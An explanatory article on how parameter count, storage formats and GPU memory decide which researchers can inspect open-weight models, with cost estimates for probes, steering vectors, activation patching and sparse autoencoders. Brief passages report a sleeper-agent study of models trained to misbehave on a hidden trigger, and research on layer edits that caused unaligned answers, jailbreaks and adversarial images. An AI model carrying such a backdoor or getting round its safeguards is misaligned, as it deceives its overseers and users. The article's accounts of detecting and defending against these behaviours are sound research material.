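# How model size and compression determine which researchers can inspect open-weight AI models

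## What it takes to look inside an open-weight model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer sets by training the program on enormous amounts of writing. Some developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic with their strongest models, keep the weights on their own servers and sell only the output. Others publish the weights as files that anyone can download, and these models are called open-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model may still keep the training data and training code private.

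Published weights matter most to interpretability researchers, who study how a model arrives at its output. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, interpretability exists because people design the procedure by which a model learns but do not specify what it learns. Besides downloading the weights, a researcher needs a machine that can hold them and run the model. Some open-weight models are small enough to run in a web browser, while the largest, as of December 2026, have more than two trillion parameters.

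### One prompt through a small model

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) includes the prompt "The capital of the state containing Birmingham is" among a hundred similar ones. Reaching the right continuation, Montgomery, seems to require a middle step, Alabama, which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Gaperon, the Llama-type model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers (successive stages of calculation) and keeps a list of 4,096 numbers for each piece of text. Models of this shape have roughly seven or eight billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards.

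The program first splits the prompt into tokens, usually words or parts of words. In *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026), an interactive teaching tool built around the older and much smaller model GPT-2, "empowers" splits into "em" and "powers". For simplicity, this example treats the Birmingham prompt as eight tokens, one per word. The model looks up a starting list of 4,096 numbers for each token in a table in its weights, and the eight lists then pass through the 32 layers in order.

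Every layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, so that the list belonging to "is" can take in something from "Birmingham" and "state". The second part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the list at each position separately. Neither part replaces the list. Each adds its result to what is already there:

new list = old list + attention output + MLP output

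This running total is the residual stream. Barez and colleagues explain that the addition makes the model convenient to study, because the residual stream after any layer equals the starting list plus everything the layers so far have added, and a researcher can separate the contributions. Attention draws only on earlier positions, so only the list for the last token, "is", can reflect the whole prompt. After layer 32, a final step turns that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the model answers correctly, Montgomery scores highest, and the program appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

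A model's parameters transform its input and stay the same whatever the prompt. Its activations are the numbers it calculates along the way for a particular text, and they normally disappear when the calculation ends. For eight tokens, a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer produces about a million activations in the residual stream alone. If the model represents Alabama at all, the evidence is among the activations. The output "Montgomery" doesn't show whether the model identified the state first or took some shortcut from Birmingham. White-box access means being able to read and change the parameters and activations as well as see the output text.

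### Why the weights sit on a GPU

Nearly all of this calculation consists of multiplying activations by weights and adding up the results. In a model like the one above, almost every weight is used for every token, so processing one token takes billions of multiplications. A graphics processing unit (GPU) suits this work because it does thousands of multiplications at once, far more than an ordinary processor (CPU).

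A GPU does arithmetic so fast that the bottleneck is supplying it with numbers. Its own memory, which sits next to the chip, can deliver trillions of bytes per second. The computer's main memory is cheaper and often larger, but its connection to the GPU is tens of times slower. A GPU that fetched the weights over that connection for every token would be idle most of the time, so the software normally copies all the weights into GPU memory once, at the start, and keeps them there. The Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU that *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) uses for its cost estimates, has 80 gigabytes of this memory.

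A researcher whose model does not fit on one GPU can spread the weights over several, keep some in main memory and accept the delay, or store each weight with fewer bits, which is called quantisation. Each option has drawbacks. Small models are easier to run, and some work tolerably on a CPU alone.

### What researchers do with the internals

Interpretability has many methods. Four of them are enough to show what kind of access the work requires.

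A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations. For the capitals example, they would run a few hundred prompts about cities whose states they already know, save the 4,096 numbers in the residual stream at the last token after, say, layer 16, and train the classifier to predict the state from them. Probing only requires reading activations.

A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change what the model does. Researchers usually compute it by averaging the activations over each of two contrasting sets of prompts, such as requests the model refuses and requests it answers, and subtracting one average from the other. They then add some multiple of the difference to the residual stream during later runs, so the method requires both reading activations and changing them while the model runs.

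In activation patching, a researcher saves the model's activations from "The capital of the state containing Los Angeles is", then runs the same prompt with Birmingham in place of Los Angeles, overwriting the activations at one layer and position with the saved ones. If the answer moves from Montgomery towards Sacramento, that location holds information the answer depends on.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second neural network that the researcher trains on the model's activations from a large body of text. It learns to rewrite each list of 4,096 numbers as a longer list in which almost every entry is zero, and the nonzero entries often correspond to something a person can name. For a model's middle layers, Barez and colleagues give a four- to eightfold expansion as standard, which here means about 16,000 to 33,000 entries. Training an SAE requires reading many activations, and checking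 that an entry does what its label suggests also requires changing activations.

Reading a model's activations provides different evidence from changing them. A probe that correctly identifies the state shows that the information is present, but later layers may never use it, so Barez and colleagues treat probes mainly as a source of hypotheses to test by patching or steering. For some purposes, it is enough to know that the information is present. They describe a 2024 experiment on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Simple probes on the residual stream scored above 99% at separating triggered from ordinary inputs, on a measure where guessing scores 50%, although the examples used to fit the probes contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. Steering also has limits, since a direction that works on one model or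 task may fail on another.

### Three ways to reach a model

None of the four methods works on output text alone, so it matters a great deal how a researcher reaches the model.

With a closed model, the researcher sends text to the developer's server and receives text back. Some developers offer slightly more through their programming interfaces (APIs), such as the scores of likely next tokens, or fine-tuning, which is further training on the customer's own examples. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined OpenAI's fine-tuning service as it stood in June 2025. Customers could upload at most 512 megabytes of data, adjust a handful of settings and watch three measures of training progress, but they could not see activations. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research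 on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) had already noted that developers were closing off their strongest models for commercial reasons and from fear of misuse, which left open how outsiders would get enough access for safety research.

An open-weight model on a hosting company's server gives the researcher hardly more access than a closed model. The company runs the published weights on its own GPUs and sells the output by the token. The activations are computed and discarded on the company's machines, and the customer receives only text. The one real advantage over a closed model is that the weights remain available to download. Miller and colleagues point out that when the developer of a closed model retires a version, nobody can replicate the findings that rest on it. However, a host may be running a quantised copy, so its output may not exactly match that of the original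 weights.

White-box access normally requires controlling, but not owning, the machine that runs the model. Solaiman and colleagues use "local hosting" for running a model on one's own hardware and "self-hosting" for a wider category that includes renting a server from a cloud company. Either way, the researcher chooses the software and can save or overwrite activations at any layer. The main exceptions are a few remote services that run a model for many researchers and return its activations.

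### Release and access

Solaiman and colleagues distinguish release from access, which arguments about "open" and "closed" AI tend to blur. Release is about whether a developer makes a component available, such as the weights, data or code, and to whom. Access is about what people need in practice to use it. The paper divides access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces, tools and skill) and utility (whether the system serves the user's purpose, for instance in their language). A developer can release a model completely while leaving it out of most people's reach. Solaiman and colleagues give the example of an open-weight model that needs more computing power than many researchers have.

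Their cost estimates from early 2025 include Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. At its original 16 bits per weight, the model needed at least 810 gigabytes of GPU memory. Loading it took 11 H100s, and processing inputs of the maximum length required a twelfth. At about $25,000 each, the GPUs cost roughly $300,000, not including the servers that hold them. A customer could buy text from the same model over the internet for $5 per million input tokens and $16 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $30 for OpenAI's closed GPT-4.

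The open model and the closed one were about equally easy to reach for someone who only wanted to ask them questions. Someone who wants to patch an activation cannot do it for $16 and needs access to GPUs. Renting GPUs by the hour lowers that threshold considerably. The paper presents all its figures as broad approximations that vary with hardware and use, but the gap between querying a model and patching its activations does not depend on the exact prices.

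In the framework, more access also brings risks. Nobody can monitor a model that runs on private hardware, and the same access that lets researchers alter its internals lets malicious users remove its safeguards. The paper separately considers the "depth" of access, meaning how much of a component an outsider may work with, and cites interpretability as an example of research that often requires the weights themselves.

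### What researchers have done with open weights

How much white-box access adds in practice is partly an empirical question, so Miller and colleagues surveyed the literature. They chose eight families of open-weight models, from GPT-2 (2019) to Llama-3 (2024), and reviewed about 550 papers that named one of them in the title or abstract, starting with the most cited. Of these, 258 described work that required the weights. They then reviewed a smaller group of papers on closed models in the same way.

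One study sorted the work into eight kinds of use. Prompting, which covers any study of inputs and outputs, is the only one that works equally well without the weights. Five are impossible without them: continuing a model's general training on large new datasets, compressing it, combining it with other models, testing it on different hardware, and modifying its workings in other ways. APIs allow limited versions of the remaining two, fine-tuning and examination, meaning the study of a model's internals. Fine-tuning appeared in 67% of the 258 papers, and examination and compression in 27% each. By contrast, all 129 papers in the sample that used GPT-4 or Claude 3 relied on prompting. A deliberate search for papers that fine-tuned closed models found eight.

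The examination papers give examples of what researchers can do by reading and changing a model's internals. One group worked out how the MLP parts of a model contribute to its predictions. Another altered single layers and found that even minor edits to one of them could lead to unaligned answers on subjects such as biotechnology and finance. Researchers in Singapore located several layers in Llama-2 and Mistral models that were critical to safe behaviour, then edited them to make the models harder to "jailbreak" (trick into ignoring their safeguards). Other researchers used their knowledge of a model's internals to craft images that controlled its output more than 80% of the time, a technique useful to both defenders and attackers.

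Miller and colleagues left out papers that merely prompted an open model, so the 27% that examined a model are a share of the papers that needed weights, not of all papers on open models. Their search also missed papers that use a model without naming it in the title or abstract. The comparison with closed models depends on what companies choose to offer. A developer could give access to activations through an API, but Miller and colleagues expect intellectual property, competition and revenue to keep such access narrow.

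Authors from universities and other educational institutions contributed to 87% of the papers. The study attributes this mostly to academics publishing more than companies do, but adds that open weights also help institutions that cannot afford to train a model from scratch. Most of the models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters and, according to the study, would likely run on a single GPU or a small cluster, depending on compression.

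## How parameter count sets the memory a model needs

The memory that a model's weights take up depends on how many there are and how much space each one gets:

memory for the weights, in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

There are 8 bits in a byte, so a model stored at 16 bits per weight takes 2 gigabytes (GB) for every billion parameters. The models that dominated the papers Miller and colleagues reviewed have 7 to 70 billion parameters, so they take up 14 to 140 GB. An 80 GB H100 GPU can hold the smaller ones whole, but not the largest.

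A running model also needs a key-value cache, which stores part of the calculation for the text so far, and some working space for intermediate results and the software itself:

total memory = weights + key-value cache + working space

*Open-Weight Frontier Models on AWS* (2026), a guide to running large models on Amazon's cloud, suggests budgeting total memory of 1.2 to 1.5 times the size of the weights, and much more for very long texts.

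### Bits per weight

Full precision here means BF16, a format with 16 bits per weight. Developers of recent large models often publish weights in shorter formats, either alongside BF16 or instead of it. These formats take slightly more space than their names suggest. MXFP4 stores each weight as a 4-bit number, which can have only 16 different values. To cover a useful range, it groups the weights into blocks of 32 and gives each block a scale, a power of two by which the software multiplies all 32 values. According to the chip maker AMD, the scale takes 8 bits. That adds a quarter of a bit to each weight, so MXFP4 uses 4.25 bits per weight. MXFP8 has the same layout with 8-bit values and uses 8.25. Nvidia's NVFP4 has blocks of only 16 weights and so uses about 4.5.

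| Format | Bits per weight | GB per billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 2.00 |
| MXFP8 | 8.25 | 1.03 |
| NVFP4 | 4.5 | 0.56 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 0.53 |

### Amazon Ergo

Amazon released Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters, on 1 December 2026. It is a good test of the formula because Amazon published it in three formats. eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* gives the download size of each format. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* gives the minimum number of GPUs each one needs, which it attributes to the documentation of SGLang, an inference server (software that runs a model fast for many requests at once).

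| Format | Size by the formula | Published size | Reported minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2,200 GB | 2,220 GB | 16 GPUs |
| MXFP8 | 1,134 GB | 1,170 GB | 8 GPUs |
| MXFP4 | 584 GB | 626 GB | 4 GPUs |

The BF16 file is within 1% of the size the formula predicts, and the small difference suggests that the exact parameter count is nearer 1.11 trillion. Even with that count, the other two files are 25 to 36 GB larger than predicted, probably because Amazon left some weights at 16 bits, as developers often do with the parts of a model that rounding harms most. If a little over 2% of Ergo's weights stayed in BF16, the formula would give both published sizes almost exactly.

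Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model* reports that Amazon has not said what hardware Ergo needs, so the GPU counts come from Mint's report. They fit the file sizes and GPU memory. The MXFP4 count is for Nvidia's GB300, which has 288 GB of memory according to SGLang's hardware list. Two GB300s hold 576 GB, too little for the 626 GB file. Three would hold it, but inference servers usually split a model equally across two, four, eight or sixteen GPUs. For the MXFP8 version, four GB300s fall 18 GB short. For BF16, eight hold 2,304 GB, which leaves only about 10 GB per GPU for the cache and working space, so the reported minimum is sixteen.

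### The key-value cache

When a model processes a token, the attention part of each layer compares that token with every earlier one. For this it needs two lists of numbers per earlier token: a key, which it uses to decide how relevant that token is, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. Keys and values do not change as the text gets longer. A model that is writing a long answer one token at a time would waste most of its effort if it recalculated them at every step, so the software keeps them in GPU memory. This store is the key-value cache, and its size is

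cache in bytes = 2 × layers × numbers per key × tokens × texts × bytes per number

The factor of 2 is there because the cache stores a value for every key. "Texts" is the number of separate prompts the model handles at the same time, because each has its own cache.

If the small model that processed the Birmingham prompt, which has 32 layers, stores 4,096 numbers for each key and each value at 16 bits (2 bytes) per number, every token adds 2 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about half a megabyte. The eight-token prompt needs 4 MB, which is negligible next to 16 GB of weights, but a text of 100,000 tokens would need 52 GB, over three times as much as the weights. Developers have found several ways to reduce this growth. In Llama 3.1 8B, which also has 32 layers, groups of attention heads (the parallel units that make up the attention part) share their keys and values, so each token stores 1,024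 numbers per key instead of 4,096. This reduces the 100,000-token cache to 13 GB.

Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, stores a fixed-size summary in most of its attention layers instead of a key and a value for every token. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 93 attention layers, of which 69 use this method, called Kimi Delta Attention, and update the summary as they read. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a technical post from the developers of the vLLM inference server, puts one layer's summary at about the size of an ordinary compressed cache for a few thousand tokens. The summary therefore takes more memory than an ordinary compressed cache when the prompt is short, but it stays the same size up to K3's limit of a million tokens. Only the other 24 layers have a cache that grows with the text.

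A company that serves thousands of long conversations at once may need as much memory for caches as for weights. Researchers studying short prompts usually need only megabytes for caches, and they can turn the cache off if they only want to read activations from a single pass over a prompt. The minimum memory they need is therefore set by the size of the weights.

### Why inactive parameters still take up memory

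Most of the largest open-weight models since the end of 2024 are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Most of their layers have many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large one, and a router picks a few experts for each token. Ergo has 256 experts in each layer. According to Mint, the router picks eight, and one more expert handles every token. Each token uses only about 55 billion of Ergo's 1.1 trillion parameters, or 5%, which are called the active parameters.

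The memory a model needs depends on its total parameters, while the amount of arithmetic depends on its active parameters, at roughly one multiplication per active parameter per token. The router chooses experts separately for every token in every layer, so the software can't predict which ones it will need. The eight-token Birmingham prompt would use at most 64 of the 256 experts in any one layer of Ergo, but the next prompt would use others. Fetching experts from main memory each time would be too slow, so all 256 are usually kept in GPU memory.

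Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters for every token. Ergo does less than a seventh as much arithmetic per token, but its weights at 16 bits take nearly three times as much memory. This suits a hosting company, because tokens from many customers keep most of the experts in use at any moment. A researcher who runs one prompt at a time has to pay for the same memory, and most of it sits idle.

Two models with the same number of active parameters can need different numbers of GPUs. Ergo and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra both have 55 billion active parameters, but Nemotron has fewer parameters in total, at 550 billion. SGLang's documentation lists eight Nvidia B200 GPUs (192 GB each) or eight B300s (288 GB each) for the BF16 version of Nemotron, while Mint reports sixteen GPUs for Ergo in the same format.

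Total size has in some cases grown much faster than active size. According to SGLang's *GLM-5*, Zhipu AI's GLM series went from 355 billion parameters with 32 billion active in GLM-4.5 to 744 billion with 40 billion active in GLM-5. The memory needed more than doubled, while the arithmetic per token rose by a quarter. In Kimi K3, however, active size grew slightly faster than total size, reaching 104 billion parameters, up from 32 billion in its predecessor, Kimi K2.

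### Running Kimi K3 and serving it

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, in MXFP4. The formula gives 1,488 GB for its 2.8 trillion parameters. Hyperstack, a GPU rental company, downloaded the files and measured 1,561 GB. The extra 73 GB probably has the same cause as in Ergo's case, because vLLM runs K3's experts in MXFP4 but several other parts of the model in BF16.

The difference determines whether K3 fits on a server with eight B200s, which has 8 × 192 = 1,536 GB of GPU memory. K3 would fit with almost 50 GB to spare if the formula were exact. The actual files are 25 GB too large, as Spheron, another rental company, points out in its deployment guide, and the cache and working space need additional memory. Eight B300s have 8 × 288 = 2,304 GB, enough for the weights with 743 GB left over.

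vLLM's *Kimi K3*, the software's setup page for the model, accordingly asks for at least eight GB300s or eight of AMD's MI355X or MI350X. On the older B200 and GB200, the vLLM developers put the minimum at sixteen GPUs. A node, meaning one server, does not always have eight GPUs, so the same sixteen can be two machines or four. Google Cloud runs K3 on two nodes with eight B200s each or on four nodes with four GB200s each. Older hardware will also do if there is enough of it. Hyperstack ran the model on 32 H100s in four nodes, a setup that it prices at $64 an hour and that has 2,560 GB of memory in total. It got a working endpoint eleven minutes after starting the software.

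All of these figures are for the least hardware that can run the model, which is well below what Moonshot recommends. Hyperstack reports that Moonshot advises deploying K3 on systems with 64 or more accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) joined by very fast connections, because larger groups run the model more efficiently. That advice is for companies with a lot of traffic. The vLLM developers describe the trade-off these companies face. Splitting the model over a small group of GPUs gives each user fast answers but leaves little memory for caches, which limits how many people the system can serve. Spreading the experts over many GPUs lets the system serve more people, until the network between the GPUs slows down each answer.

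A researcher who wants to read K3's activations on a few thousand short prompts doesn't have to handle such traffic, so they need eight GPUs with 288 GB each, or the equivalent, rather than the 64. The vLLM developers say that K3 "can barely fit" in one of Nvidia's eight-B300 servers, which have 2,304 GB. That agrees with the rule of 1.2 to 1.5 times the weights, which gives 1,870 to 2,340 GB.

### Two traps in published sizes

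Published sizes can be misleading partly because some software counts in binary gigabytes, which are about 7% larger than ordinary ones, but labels them "GB". *Open-Weight Frontier Models on AWS* gives the size of Qwen3.5-397B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as 806.8 GB, while the benchmark notes *MI355X · ROCm 7.2 · SGLang v0.5.9* give 752 GB. Both figures are almost certainly for the same files. The AWS guide also lists a server with eight B300s at 2,144 GB rather than 2,304 GB, and the two numbers agree if the smaller one is in binary gigabytes.

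Errors in a model's files can be much larger. On Hugging Face, where most developers publish their weights, a large model comes with an index file that lists its total size. The AWS guide found several of these totals to be wrong by a factor of about two. The index for GLM-4.7 lists 358.3 GB, but the files add up to 716.7 GB, because the number of parameters was entered instead of the number of bytes. The index for DeepSeek-V3.2 lists too large a size, 1,370.8 GB for files that total 689.5 GB. Multiplying the parameter count by the bits per weight quickly reveals both errors.

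### Growth from 2023 to 2026

The table lists some of the largest open-weight models of the period. The last two columns show the formula's result for each model at 16 and 4.25 bits per weight, whether or not the developer published the model in that format. The 16-bit figure for Kimi K3 is hypothetical.

| Weights published | Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | At 16 bits | At 4.25 bits |
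|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Llama 2 70B | Meta | 70 | 140 GB | 37 GB |
| September 2023 | Falcon 180B | Technology Innovation Institute | 180 | 360 GB | 96 GB |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 405 | 810 GB | 215 GB |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 671 | 1,342 GB | 356 GB |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 1,000 | 2,000 GB | 531 GB |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 1,599 | 3,198 GB | 849 GB |
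| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2,800 | 5,600 GB | 1,488 GB |
| By August 2026 | Qwen3.8 | Alibaba | 2,446 | 4,892 GB | 1,299 GB |
| October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 1,000 | 2,000 GB | 531 GB |
| December 2026 | Ergo | Amazon | 1,100 | 2,200 GB | 584 GB |

The counts for DeepSeek V4-Pro and Qwen3.8 come from the AWS guide, as listed on Hugging Face in August 2026. The entry for Kimi K2 comes from the project description indexed by Ecosyste.ms (2025), and the entry for Mistral Large 4 from Stanciuc (2026), *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Size has not risen with every release. The two big models of the last quarter of 2026, from Mistral and Amazon, are less than half the size of Kimi K3.

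Two important hardware thresholds are how much one GPU can hold and how much one node can hold. An 80 GB GPU such as the H100 can hold the weights of a model with about 40 billion parameters at 16 bits per weight, or about 150 billion at 4.25 bits. In 2023, Llama 2 70B exceeded the 16-bit limit, and Falcon 180B exceeded both. Some quite capable models still fit on one GPU because their weights are stored in fewer bits. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which has 117 billion parameters, in August 2025 at about 4 bits per weight, and according to NVIDIA it fits on a single 80 GB GPU.

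The next threshold is the memory of one node. A node of eight H100s has 640 GB, enough for 320 billion parameters at 16 bits or 1.2 trillion at 4.25. Llama 3.1 405B exceeded the 16-bit limit in July 2024, which is why the estimate by Solaiman and colleagues came to eleven or twelve H100s. At about 4 bits, such a node could still hold the largest models for nearly two more years. For Kimi K2.6, a later version of Kimi K2 with a trillion parameters, vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* lists a hardware requirement of eight H200s (a version of the H100 with more memory) or about 640 GB in total. DeepSeek V4-Pro, from April 2026, is too large for eight H100s even at 4.25 bits, but newer nodes can hold it. AMD's *Example* runs V4-Pro on a single server with eight MI355X GPUs, with the attention parts at 8 bits and the experts at 4.

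A model too large for one node's memory needs several. The number depends on the hardware generation. Kimi K3 takes four nodes of H100s or two of B200s, but only one of B300s. Qwen3.8 at 16 bits is too large for any single server in the AWS guide. By the formula, it would take three nodes of B300s, and the guide's preferred option is a rack of 72 linked GB200s with 13.4 terabytes of memory. Alibaba's 8-bit version halves the weights to about 2,450 GB, which is still about 150 GB too large for a B300 node.

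Between Falcon 180B in September 2023 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, the largest model in the table grew almost sixteenfold. Over roughly the same period, the memory of Nvidia's leading data-centre GPU grew from 80 to 288 GB, a factor of 3.6, and storing each parameter in 4.25 bits instead of 16 reduced the memory a model needs by a factor of 3.8. Together, these changes offset most of the growth in model size, so the newest eight-GPU server in 2026 can load K3 at 4 bits about as easily as eight H100s could load Falcon at 16 bits in 2023. A laboratory still using the eight H100s it bought in 2023 benefits only from the shorter formats and cannot load K3 even at 4 bits.

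### Small models kept appearing

As the largest models grew, developers kept releasing small ones, often alongside them. The Qwen3.5 family includes the 397-billion-parameter model above and versions with 0.8, 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The AWS guide lists the smallest at 1.7 GB, the 9-billion version at 19.3 GB and the 27-billion version at 55.6 GB, so even the 27-billion one fits on an H100 without quantisation.

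Some small models also use a mixture-of-experts design. SGLang's *Nemotron3 Nano* describes an Nvidia model with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. Nvidia publishes it in BF16, 8-bit and 4-bit versions, and the BF16 weights take about 60 GB. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b runs on a consumer graphics card with 16 GB of memory. DeepSeek's V4-Flash, published in April 2026 together with V4-Pro, has 291 billion parameters, but its files total 159.6 GB. They would barely fit on two H100s, while a single B300 can hold them with more than 100 GB left over.

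## What inspection adds to the cost of running a model

A researcher with enough GPU memory for a model's weights can run the model, but inspecting it takes more memory, and how much more depends on the method. A probe adds a few megabytes. For a model with 70 billion parameters, training the networks needed for the most detailed kind of circuit tracing would take about 400 times as much memory as the weights.

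Researchers usually count computing time in passes. A forward pass runs a text once through all the layers, from first to last. Most examples below use a model with 80 layers and a hidden size of 8,192, the same as Llama 3.1 70B. Hidden size is the length of the list of numbers the model keeps for each token.

### Reading activations

To read activations, a researcher attaches a hook to a layer, which is a small function that copies the layer's output while the model runs. This takes one forward pass. The copies of the residual stream take up

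bytes = tokens × layers × hidden size × 2

where the 2 is there because each number has 16 bits. For a text of 1,500 tokens, the 80-layer model produces 1,500 × 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes, or 1.97 GB. That is little next to the 140 GB of weights, and the hook can move each copy to the computer's main memory straight away. Saving the internal activations of the MLPs as well costs more, because an MLP in Llama 3.1 70B works with lists of 28,672 numbers per token.

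### Probes and steering vectors

Few experiments need every activation. A probe on one layer at the last token needs 16 KB per prompt, so a thousand prompts take 16 MB, and a laptop can train the probe in seconds. A researcher who doesn't know which layer to probe can save activations from all 80 layers in the same passes, which takes about 1.3 GB for the thousand prompts, and train a probe on each layer.

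Making a steering vector takes just as little compute. Two sets of a hundred prompts require 200 forward passes, and the resulting vector takes up 16 KB. Adding it to the residual stream requires 8,192 additions per token, compared with billions of multiplications for the rest of the model. Most of the compute goes into finding a layer and a strength that work, because the model has to write new answers for every combination. Testing ten layers and five strengths on a hundred prompts requires 5,000 answers.

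### Activation patching

Activation patching needs one run to save the activations, one unpatched run for comparison, and a separate run for each location tested. For a 200-token prompt in an 80-layer model, testing every layer at every position takes 80 × 200 = 16,000 forward passes, which process 3.2 million tokens. Memory use hardly grows, since the saved activations take only 262 MB. The layers before the patched one give the same results as in the unpatched run, so software that skips them saves about half the arithmetic.

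Patching the residual stream shows where information is, but not which part of the model put it there. To find that out, researchers patch individual attention heads or MLP neurons (single entries in an MLP's internal list). *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) explains that the number of runs is proportional to the number of prompts times the number of components. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, and Google's Gemma 2 9B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 42 layers, about 600,000 in total. For the strongest models, *AtP* (2024) puts the number of possible components at "billions or more".

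*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports how long it takes to patch single neurons in Gemma 2 9B. In a layer, 2,416 patches took 16.4 seconds on one task and 5,664 took 21.8 seconds on another, which is roughly 4 to 7 milliseconds per patch. At that rate, patching every neuron in the model would take 40 to 70 minutes for one prompt and three to five days for a hundred prompts.

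### A small experiment and its running time

Many patching experiments are much smaller than that. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) studied how a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. Their main model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers and 3.2 billion parameters. At 16 bits per weight it takes about 6.4 GB, so it fits easily on one of the 40 GB A100 GPUs they used. Both authors list a high school as their affiliation.

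Each prompt had five worked examples of a task, such as writing a word in capitals, followed by a new word. Cheng and Zhang averaged the activations at one position over ten prompts for one task, inserted the average while the model ran prompts for another task, and checked whether the model switched tasks. Eight tasks give 56 ordered pairs. With 28 layers and ten test prompts per pair, one sweep required 15,680 patched runs and took about two hours, or slightly under half a second per run. Replacing the activations at many positions at once took about four hours.

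The experiment illustrates why researchers use patching even though probes take much less compute. From the fifth layer on, a probe on the last token of the examples identified the task every time, but replacing the activation at that token never made the model switch tasks, at any layer. When Cheng and Zhang replaced the activations at all the example tokens in the ninth layer, the model switched tasks in up to 96% of runs for the best pair of tasks, but in only a small minority of runs on average across pairs.

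Repeating the two-hour sweep on Llama 3.1 70B would take almost three times as many runs, because the model has 80 layers, and about 22 times as much arithmetic per run. At the same arithmetic speed, it would take about five days. That is probably an overestimate, since a model with 3 billion parameters rarely keeps an A100 fully busy. The 70B model's weights alone need at least two 80 GB GPUs.

### Attribution patching

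Attribution patching replaces thousands of runs with an estimate. It uses gradients, which show how much the model's output score would change if one activation changed slightly. The software can calculate the gradients for all activations at once in a backward pass, which works through the layers from last to first. The researcher then estimates the effect of each patch as

estimated effect = (new activation − old activation) × gradient

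summed over the numbers in the activation. The recipe in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) takes two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass. These replace all 16,000 passes of the earlier example, and they cover heads and neurons too. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, needed 3.1 seconds per prompt to do this for a model with 2.8 billion parameters on a single L40S, a GPU with 48 GB of memory.

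A backward pass saves time but uses more memory. In an ordinary forward pass, the software discards a layer's intermediate results as soon as the next layer has its input. A backward pass needs those results again, because the effect of changing one number in a multiplication depends on the number it is multiplied by. The software therefore has to keep the results from all 80 layers until the backward pass reaches them. Each MLP in Llama 3.1 70B produces three lists of 28,672 numbers per token that the backward pass needs. For a prompt of 200 tokens, that is 34 MB per layer, which is about what an ordinary pass holds at a time, while a backward pass needs 2.8 GB for all the layers. For 1,500 tokens, it needs about 21 GB. The attention parts and each additional prompt in the batch add more.

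PyTorch, the software library that most researchers use, calculates a gradient for every weight unless they switch this off. Attribution patching doesn't use those gradients, and they would take up another 140 GB. A researcher who is still short of memory can keep the intermediate results of only some layers and recalculate the others during the backward pass, which adds roughly as much computation as one more forward pass.

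The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation, but patches are often too large for this to hold. Zhang and Wang compared estimated and exact effects for the five attention heads that mattered most in each task. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average error was about 20% of the range of true effects on two tasks and 53% on a third, which asked the model to complete factual statements. In GPT-2, one head ranked seventh in importance by exact patching but 27th by the estimates.

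The correction takes a second backward pass to measure how the gradient itself changes. Repeating it in five steps reduced the error from 20% to 3.5% on one of the two easier tasks, but only from 53% to 49% on the factual task. An older method, integrated gradients, was about as accurate on smaller models, but on Llama 3.1 8B it would have needed 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 days on one GPU for each task.

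Attribution patching can fail altogether on some models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between estimated and exact effects in π0.5, a model that controls robots. In a mixture-of-experts model, the gradient also cannot capture the effect of a patch that makes the router pick different experts, because the router's choice changes abruptly.

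Most researchers therefore use the estimates to choose which components to patch exactly. Zhang and colleagues also use the exact patches to measure the typical error of the estimates. They patch 256 neurons per layer exactly, take the median error in a small sample of those, and correct the estimates for all the other neurons by that amount. On Gemma 2 9B, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26% compared with spending the same time on exact patches alone. It took one to two seconds per layer.

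### Training a sparse autoencoder

None of the methods so far involves training anything larger than a probe. An SAE is much larger. According to Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, it consists mainly of two tables of weights. The encoder turns an activation into feature values, and the decoder turns them back. Each has one weight for every combination of a feature and a number in the activation, so

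SAE parameters ≈ 2 × hidden size × features

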